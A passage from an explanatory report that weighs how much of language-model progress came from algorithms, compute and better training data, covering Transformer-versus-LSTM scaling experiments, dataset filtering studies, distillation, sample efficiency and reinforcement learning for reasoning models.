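Kaplan's model is so large that its limited size causes hardly any error, but it was trained on too little text. A developer following Chinchilla's rule could match it with about a seventh of the compute. At 10^19 FLOP, the two rules give almost the same loss. The gain from Chinchilla's rule grows with compute because Kaplan's model sizes move further from the best ones.

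This part of the result is a calculation that assumes developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used. The better rule, Chinchilla's, also calls for more text, so a defender of the scaling claim could count part of the gain as a benefit of data.

### Adding up the gains

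At the compute the group takes as typical of notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains since the LSTM are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Later Transformer components and mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88%. The total works out to a gain of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. It is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the group thinks the gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, small innovations they missed, or errors in the measured slopes.

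For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring in hardware. A university laboratory with a small budget would therefore have benefited much less from a decade of better algorithms than a company at the frontier did.

### The rate of progress depends on the starting point

If researchers stopped inventing new methods, and a company trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design every year with more compute than the year before, how fast would its algorithms be improving?

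Gundlach and colleagues show that the rate of progress has no single correct value, because it depends on which model is the baseline. The company's models gain about 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, because they move further along a steeper curve. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every token, stays twofold every year, so by that measure their rate of progress is zero.

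This changes how to read a statement such as "the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months". The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, and with that steady growth a single invention from 2017 could look like a steady stream of inventions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise says that, because compute and software grew together, existing estimates of software progress may include gains that only rising compute made possible.

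It also weakens predictions based on the historical rate, because progress relative to the LSTM could continue for years even if nobody finds anything better than today's Transformers.

### How far does the result hold?

The scaling experiments trained very weak language models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. By the 6ND rule, the biggest runs used around 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. Even the lower of the losses compared above, a total of 4.4 per token, is equivalent to choosing among about 80 equally likely tokens.

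Over that distance, a small error in the slopes produces a large error in the total gain. When the group changed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves tied to the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the other constants alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, although those curves no longer match the losses of the small models. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the total of 3,360.

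The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and there is very little research on scaling LSTMs. An LSTM's performance also depends on its training settings. A well-known LSTM recipe from 2017 included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but turning it off lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The group tuned the size of the training steps separately for each kind of network and found that one layer worked better than two, but they accept that better settings could narrow the gap.

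An estimate from outside the group suggests a large gain by 2017, though smaller than 77-fold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. Another comparison gave about a 50-fold gain. The paper compares the Transformer with the best competing systems of the time, so one would expect a smaller gain than over a plain LSTM.

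The flat twofold gain for mixture of experts may be too low. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that this gain also grows with compute, and predicts that it can exceed sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. But Gundlach and colleagues consider the newer ways of scaling these models outside the period they studied.

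Other gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The fastest rule trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as the standard rule, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. Some apparent algorithmic progress in small models may therefore be useless in frontier models.

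Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data or post-training, so their results cover only part of software progress. The research organisation Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends strongly on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which still uses the older figures, describes the evidence for this as suggestive but inconclusive.

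### A check from speed records

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, also measures progress at small scale. Contestants use eight graphics processors to train a model about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same training text, so better data can't help. The records suggest that the compute needed to train such a model fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, much more slowly than the roughly threefold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimated.

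The small-scale LSTM and Transformer experiments imply almost the same rate as the speedrun, 1.58 times a year for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. This agreement is partly luck, because the 1.58 figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to Transformers, whereas the speedrun began with a Transformer. From 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8-fold. Some of the contestants' tricks may work only for models of that size, and the experiments probably missed some real improvements. The speedrun records support the idea that progress at a fixed small scale has been slow, but they can't show how much faster it was at the frontier.

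### Compute did the work, or the Transformer made it worth buying

One can read these results as support for the scaling claim. Without the growth in compute, the Transformer would have been a useful improvement over the LSTM, perhaps 6 times in very small models, and the other inventions would have added little. On this reading, most of what earlier studies called algorithmic progress appeared only because companies kept buying more chips.

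Forethought adds that growing compute makes good algorithms easier to find. At small scale, a new design may be only slightly better than a well-tuned old one, so noticing the improvement takes skill. If the Transformer were still undiscovered in 2026, researchers who tried even a badly built one could hardly miss its advantage over an LSTM. On this view, the Transformer's inventors brought forward a discovery that others would have made anyway as compute grew.

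The same numbers also support the opposite reading, that companies bought more compute because the Transformer made it worth buying. Matching a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have taken an LSTM hundreds of times as much compute, even if the Transformer's developer had followed Kaplan's rule. Few companies would have increased their spending so quickly if each improvement had cost that much.

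Counting arithmetic operations (FLOP) may even understate the Transformer's contribution, because it leaves out how much longer an LSTM would have taken to use the same compute. An LSTM, like other standard recurrent networks, has to finish one token before it starts the next, so much of a large computer sits idle. The Transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, which lets developers spread the work across many processors. Sanderson and colleagues consider this its key benefit.

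Progress may have required a network that scales well, but not necessarily the Transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a modern recurrent network that can also process a passage in parallel during training, using 672 trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. Over almost five orders of magnitude of compute, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Transformer for the same compute. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM, so an independent replication would be valuable. If the result holds, the growing gap that Gundlach and colleagues found comes from the old LSTM design rather than from recurrence itself. But the xLSTM appeared seven years after the Transformer and is itself a new algorithm, so its success doesn't show that compute alone would have been enough.

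The Transformer gets credit for a factor of about 6 if it is counted before the growth in compute, and 352 if it is counted afterwards. The order matters because the Transformer and compute are what economists call complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. The scaling claim is right that few new algorithms mattered much, at least in pretraining up to 2023, but it would be wrong to conclude that algorithms contributed little.

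### How much compute does discovery take?

Compute may also limit how many algorithms researchers can discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. It estimates how much compute was used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation.

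Many algorithmic innovations took surprisingly little compute to develop. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the figure that Gundlach and colleagues use for a 2023 model. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount, in many cases because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently, which researchers could show without a full training run. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations even if nobody had been allowed to use more compute than it took to train GPT-2.

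However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett counts only what successful papers reported. His totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that showed an idea still helped in large models. These omissions could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments.

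Researchers with limited compute might therefore think of a scale-dependent method but fail to recognise its value. In small tests by Sanderson and colleagues, methods they had classed as dependent on compute made smaller models worse and matched the baseline only in larger ones. A researcher with access only to the smaller models would have had good reason to abandon these methods.

### What happens if compute growth slows?

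If algorithms and compute are complements, a slowdown in compute would also slow the gains from algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models. In the usual one, an AI system's capability is the quality of its algorithms, A, multiplied by its training compute, T. Doubling A always doubles capability. In an extreme alternative, algorithms help only up to the level that compute can support:

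capability = min(A, T) × T

With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until T grows too. If compute stopped growing, capability would stagnate no matter how good the algorithms became.

They offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover only a period of rapidly growing compute.

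Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long the delay might be. They forecast the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of the tasks a system completes with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and growth in compute for experiments limits how fast efficiency improves. If training compute and experiment compute both grow half as fast, so does the horizon, because compute affects it both directly and through algorithms. Using OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, they expect systems to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2033, instead of by 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay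 is seven years.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that experiments are limited by compute and not by a shortage of researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute. They estimated that it largely can in their baseline model, but hardly at all in a version where experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Their data were too limited to settle which model is right.

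Researchers can also get more from a fixed amount of compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists better extrapolation from small experiments, more efficient experiments, approaches that rely less on compute, and improvements that need no experiments. AI systems could speed up this work by doing more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the recent effect at 9%, based on a survey of Anthropic engineers that they think overstates the benefit. They expect the effect to grow. The calculation ignores scale dependence, which would make such an acceleration harder if new methods continue to need more compute to produce gains.

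Forethought argues that scale dependence makes future progress harder to predict in both directions. If compute stops growing, progress will probably be slower than in the past. But if compute grows another 100,000-fold before stopping, researchers may find methods they could not have recognised at today's scale, and past progress is little guide to how good those methods would be.

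## How much "algorithmic" progress was really better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all the models in their scaling experiments on the same web text dataset, C4, so the experiments could not detect gains from better text. Most estimates of software progress would count such gains as algorithmic, which could make the scaling claim look weaker than it is.

### How text gets better without growing

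Most language models learn largely from web pages, and many developers get these pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how much cleaning up this text helps. They started with a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. At each model size, they kept the network design and training procedure the same and changed only the dataset. Their main score averages 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

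A web page arrives as code, so cleaning starts with a program that extracts the text and leaves out menus and other clutter. Common Crawl supplies text that it has already extracted, and several well-known datasets, including C4, use it. Using either of two other programs instead raised the score by at least 2.5 points.

Developers then remove duplicates, because duplicates encourage a model to memorise passages and make the text less varied. Li and colleagues compared two ways of doing this and found almost no difference in the scores, so they chose the one that scales better to very large collections.

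The choice of filter mattered much more. Simple rules can remove obvious spam. To filter further, developers train a small program, called a classifier, on examples of good and bad text, use it to grade every page, and keep the pages with the highest grades. After the same amount of training, a model with 7 billion parameters scored from 35% to 44% on the MMLU exam, depending on the details of the filter. A simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words worked best, provided its examples were well chosen. Human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training text.

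Developers also choose the mixture, meaning how much text comes from ordinary web pages, encyclopedias, code and other sources. Adding reputable sources doesn't guarantee a better dataset. RefinedWeb, made entirely of filtered Common Crawl pages, produced better models than two datasets that also included sources such as Wikipedia. But those two datasets also used the poorer text extraction, so the mixture may not be the reason.

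The final dataset contains 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion of those tokens used a seventh as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 7B and scored 5 points higher on MMLU. This comparison is less controlled than the others because Meta used its own training procedure and hasn't released its training text. But both models are standard Transformers of about the same size, so better text is the most likely explanation.

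### Learning from another model

Distillation also improves the data, by training a small "student" model to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities are especially useful because they show the student which other tokens would have been reasonable.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. It kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took only 3% of the teacher's compute. Studies of software progress usually count only the student's training, so this would appear as a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without its teacher, and training both took 103% of the teacher's compute. These studies can therefore count gains that came from the teacher's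 compute as improvements in software.

Distillation could produce a single jump in efficiency or a continuing trend. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. A reader objected that once every company distils its small models, they should improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to continue the trend, because a better large model each year produces a better small model of the same size, so ever smaller models can reach any given score. The reader accepted this for small models of a fixed size. On this account, the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling because companies keep paying to train better large models.

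### The argument that data did most of the work

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". His main example compares Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

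Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. He suspects that Llama 2 would answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests models on that. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from a change in what models are trained on. The progress is real for people who want help with mathematics or code, but it doesn't mean that the newer model would learn more from the same text.

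Millidge also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply expert-written and expert-labelled data. Each took in around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI companies. This shows that AI companies value such data, but not how much compute it saves them. Millidge admits that his case is in theory "just vibes", based on his experience in the field. The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, and training on more text takes more compute.

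Jack Morris makes a broader argument in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He says the basic methods behind the four big breakthroughs in language models existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough opened up a new source of data:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks, 2012 | ImageNet, a large database of labelled images |
| Transformers, 2017 | The text of the web |
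| Training on human feedback, 2022 | People's judgements of which answers are better |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris thinks other network designs would have worked if nobody had invented these. As evidence, he describes researchers who spent about a year adapting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. He thinks this hints at an upper limit on what any method can learn from a given dataset.

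But two designs can perform equally well even if both are far from such a limit. The LSTMs and Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues compared also learned from the same text, yet the LSTM needed up to 29 times as much compute. The state-space model matched the Transformer only after its designers made hundreds of changes to it. The match supports Morris's view that the Transformer was replaceable, but not the idea that algorithms hardly matter.

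His table also shows why credit is hard to divide between methods and data. A reader of Byrnes's essay noted that tasks with checkable answers were useless for training language models until someone found a method for using them. As with the Transformer and compute, progress required both the method and the data.

### Testing seven recipes on seven datasets

Millidge proposed training an old and a new kind of model on both old and new data, with the same compute each time, to see where the gains came from. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a similar experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset.

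The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. They differed in how they adjusted parameters, how they encoded word order and which functions they used inside the artificial neurons, among other things. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on a far larger part of the web and selects text that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model.

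Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they tried models of different sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. Since losses aren't comparable between models trained on different texts, they compared the models on ten relatively easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each newer recipe and dataset from the scores.

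At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one increased compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one increased it by a factor of 3.7. By this measure, the gain from data improvements was 3.24 times the gain from model improvements.

The gain came mostly from the quality of the text rather than the quantity. Developers often treat 20 tokens per parameter as close to optimal, and at that ratio a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has more than that, so the old dataset was unlikely to run short. The experiment is therefore evidence that data mattered more than model design, but it doesn't directly support the part of the scaling claim that credits *more* data.

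Multiplying the two gains would overstate their combined effect. Their product is about 44 (12.0 × 3.7), but when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the dataset together, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years (1.57^6). Even the top of their error range, 1.65 times a year, gives only about 20 times.

They nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because they could predict test scores fairly well by adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset. This sum explained 88% of the variation among the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. But gains that add in points multiply in compute only if the old combination gains the same number of points from every doubling of compute. Suppose new data adds 6 points, a new recipe adds 3, and both together add 9. If the old combination's score rises faster after the first 6 points, matching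 the last 3 takes a smaller multiple of compute than matching the first 3. The 12% of variation that the sum doesn't explain may also include some real interaction between recipe and data.

With a combined gain of 15, the new recipe contributes a factor of 3.7 if it is added before the new data, but only about 1.25 if it is added afterwards. The new data contributes a factor of 12 if added first and about 4 if added second. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale gives data about 72% of the credit. Data contributes more in either order, but the combined gain is much smaller than 44, the product of 3.7 and 12, and far smaller than the 729 that the threefold yearly gain estimated by Ho and colleagues would produce in six years.

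Several features of the experiment could exaggerate the importance of data. The largest runs used less than a thousandth of the compute of a typical notable model from 2023. Small models benefit especially from careful filtering because they have little capacity. Patel and Han think large models may do better with more text of mixed quality. If the filter is too strict, a large model may have to train on the same text dozens of times. Many improvements in model design also exist to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and small runs hardly need them. Patel and Han say that preventing these breakdowns, more than saving compute, was probably the main value of model research.

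The results also depended on the choice of tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or problem-solving could have given very different results. Patel and Han also couldn't tune every training setting, and they expect the uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars show.

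Most of the datasets are selections from the same Common Crawl archive. Choosing better pages from a finite archive doesn't add new ones, so it is unlikely to keep producing a 12-fold gain every six years. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and they didn't test synthetic data or material written by paid experts.

### Why other estimates give data less credit

Ho and colleagues estimated the 22,000-fold gain from how well models predict fixed test texts, mostly from Wikipedia. Training on practice questions for a mathematics exam does little to improve those predictions. As Byrnes notes, better data can therefore greatly improve exam scores while hardly affecting this kind of estimate. Much of the disagreement arises because Millidge is talking about how well models do the tasks people test, whereas the 22,000-fold estimate is about predicting text.

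Gundlach and colleagues can explain most of the gain in predicting text without better data. They account for 3,360-fold of the 22,000-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. If better data explained that entire factor, it would account for about 19% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. This 19% limit depends on their extrapolation from very small models, so data's share could be larger if they overestimated the Transformer's advantage.

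Ho's own analysis once seemed to support a larger role for data, because most of the measured gain came from models using data more efficiently. Ho now calls this weak evidence, since small changes in how the group fitted the formula sometimes meant that most of the gain was attributed to parameters instead.

Gundlach and colleagues also use the comparison of datasets by Li and colleagues to argue against giving data too much credit. Most of the older web datasets in it are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. But the comparison also shows a gain of about 10 times for the dataset that Li and colleagues built. Progress in data may therefore have been as uneven as progress in algorithms, with much of it coming from one change, better trained filters.

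Li and colleagues also found that datasets that did well with small models usually did well with larger ones. They tested ten data-cleaning methods on models of different sizes. Scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 400 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. A good dataset is therefore likely to remain good as models grow, at least up to 7 billion parameters, although its advantage could still shrink.

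Byrnes tries to separate data from other kinds of progress by asking why it has become so cheap to match GPT-2. OpenAI's training run in 2019 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

600 = 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8

Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the hardware, and 8 to better data. Better data accounts for about 45% of the improvement that didn't come from cheaper hardware, measured on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account was plausible and didn't check them in detail. His guesses of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms are still fairly close to the 12.0 and 3.7 that Patel and Han later measured, also with small models and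 general tests.

He leaves some advances out of this calculation. Training on human feedback, reasoning at length before answering and the ability to handle images all made models more useful, but he doesn't think they fit naturally into an efficiency figure. Methods that let models handle longer texts are also important, but he doesn't know how to put a number on them.

Readers of his essay disagreed about which improvements to credit to data and which to algorithms. One argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. Another remarked that a program, not a person, had selected the educational web pages used to train nanochat. A reader also saw evidence of better algorithms in Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that used about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Byrnes replied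 that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. Without an experiment that changes one thing at a time, either explanation could be right.

Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent methods both matter, but that neither fully explains the fast progress. Models had improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more naturally than scale-dependent methods do. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

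### What catching up shows

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, uses the speed at which rivals catch up as evidence that data drives progress. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can train on answers collected through a leading model's public interface, but it can't see the leader's training settings or small improvements to the network. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those secrets drove most of the progress.

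But a model's answers also depend on its compute and algorithms. If a company invented a much better network and used it to build the best model in the world, its rivals could still learn a great deal from the model's answers, even though the advance was entirely algorithmic. The ease of copying therefore shows that data is enough for rivals to catch up, but it doesn't show that the leader got ahead because of data.

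Rivals can also catch up without distillation, by copying published methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the methods behind its leading models. Ho, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, cautions against explaining the gap between American and Chinese models by distillation alone.

### How much data should learning take?

Patel also argues that AI developers have made little progress on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to become competent at something. A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have taken in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times.

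Patel disputes the explanation that evolution did much of the learning for us, because the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution can't have given each of us a fully trained brain, though it may have given us good ways of learning.

Another explanation is that larger networks need less data, and the brain has far more connections than any current model has parameters. The scaling law gives a rough idea of how much size could help. With the constants Gundlach and colleagues use, the best division of compute makes the error from limited size about 0.82 times the error from limited data. An infinitely large model would have no error from size, so it could allow 1.82 times as much error from data and still have the same loss. Error from data shrinks as D^(−0.28), so the data it needs falls by a factor of:

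1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. The factor would be larger for many real models, because companies often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more than the recommended amount of text. For a model trained on 100 times the recommended tokens per parameter, the formula gives a factor of about 200. That is still far below 50,000, although nobody has tested the formula on anything close to an infinitely large model.

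*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that the comparison is unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours already has many years' experience of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers disguised objects such as ladders and enemies in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise them. Players finished the normal game in under two minutes but took over 20 minutes to finish the disguised one. A trained language model can also learn quickly, for instance by picking up an unfamiliar notation from a single example.

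The essay also counts everything a child sees, hears and feels, which may amount to as much data as a leading model gets. Byrnes replied that people who are blind from birth, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else, despite receiving far less sensory data. He added that nobody can yet give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author accepted that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but expected them to need more compute.

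Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that much larger networks, trained in big steps on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, might learn more like people do. If that worked, large datasets would matter less, and today's dependence on them would turn out to be a weakness of current algorithms.

For now, that dependence makes progress expensive. Patel says each new skill takes example answers and grading guides from at least hundreds of human experts. This partly supports the plateau claim, because a model that needs so many examples will struggle to learn skills that few people have. But Patel thinks AI can still be useful, because a company has to teach a model a skill only once and can then spread the cost over billions of uses.

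### Could AI improve the data?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind that automated researchers could find by changing the dataset, training a model on it and seeing whether the scores improved. Patel and Han agree that automating this work could greatly speed up progress in data.

Such trials would take little compute on small models. In experiments by Li and colleagues, training a model with 400 million parameters took about 26 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, compared with 3,700 hours for one with 7 billion. An automated researcher could therefore try about 140 datasets on small models with the compute needed for one larger run, then test the best few at larger sizes.

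Ho suggests that compute shortages might therefore hold back data improvements less than scale-dependent algorithms. Automated researchers would still need a good way to judge the results, since a dataset chosen for its scores on easy multiple-choice tests may be poor for other work. Patel and Han warn that better selection can improve a dataset only up to a limit when all its pages come from the same archive.

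## Which input explains the gains of reasoning models?

Most estimates of software progress cover only pretraining. OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Since then, much of the progress has come from a later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward to think at length before it answers. Dividing the credit among compute, data and algorithms is even harder for this stage than for pretraining, because the method was partly new, uses a great deal of computation, and needs tasks that developers had to build for it.

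### How the training works

Developers usually train a pretrained model on some worked solutions first, so that it learns by imitation to write out its reasoning. Then they switch to reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure, tested at Meta on mathematics problems with known answers.

At each step, the model receives 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned. If the thinking in an attempt reaches about 12,000 tokens, the software cuts it off and makes the model give an answer. A verifier, a procedure for checking answers, then scores each attempt.

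Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these differences. If only one attempt had been right, it would have been 0.94 above the average, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

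If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues leave such problems out of the calculation, and permanently remove any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time. Developers therefore need many problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and the problems must get harder as the model improves.

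*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect. Before reinforcement learning, a model's 16 attempts at one programming problem used three strategies. Afterwards, all 16 used just one of those three, a form of binary search. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training can also give a model new abilities.

The verifier grades only the result, so training also reinforces any wrong turn that the model later corrected. One score for thousands of tokens is very little to learn from. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), puts the information per arithmetic operation at less than a ten-thousandth of what a model gets from predicting the next token. (Ord is a philosopher at the University of Oxford.)

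For a mathematics problem, the developer needs only a question and an answer to check against. Other skills need an environment, which is a task with its own files, tools and grader. In one environment, the model might have to fix a fault in a large program, and the grader would then run tests on the result. In another, the model might get eight graphics processors and be scored on how well it trains a small language model.

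### Thinking time is compute too

A reasoning model also uses more compute to answer each question, which developers call inference compute. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer, and about 3 × 10^14 FLOP if it produces 15,000 tokens of thinking and answer. If training the model took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, 40 million of the longer answers would use as much compute as training.

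The usual measures of software progress leave out inference compute, so they count a higher score as better software even when it comes from longer reasoning that uses 30 times as much computation per answer. Longer reasoning also increases the compute needed for training, since the model has to generate thousands of tokens for every attempt.

### The case for a new method

The first reasoning models needed little extra training, which is the best reason to attribute their gains to the method. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their scores on a test. They then found the compute at which the curve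 reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9. Across three tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. If the total gain is 10 and training compute rose by a factor of 1.2, the extra compute accounts for about 8% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the method, the new training problems and longer thinking account for the other 92%.

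Ho and Berg suggest that this step was plausibly a larger advance than the Transformer, at least on these tests. That is consistent with the 2024 study's estimate of a factor of about 10 for the Transformer, but not with the factor of 352 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for large models.

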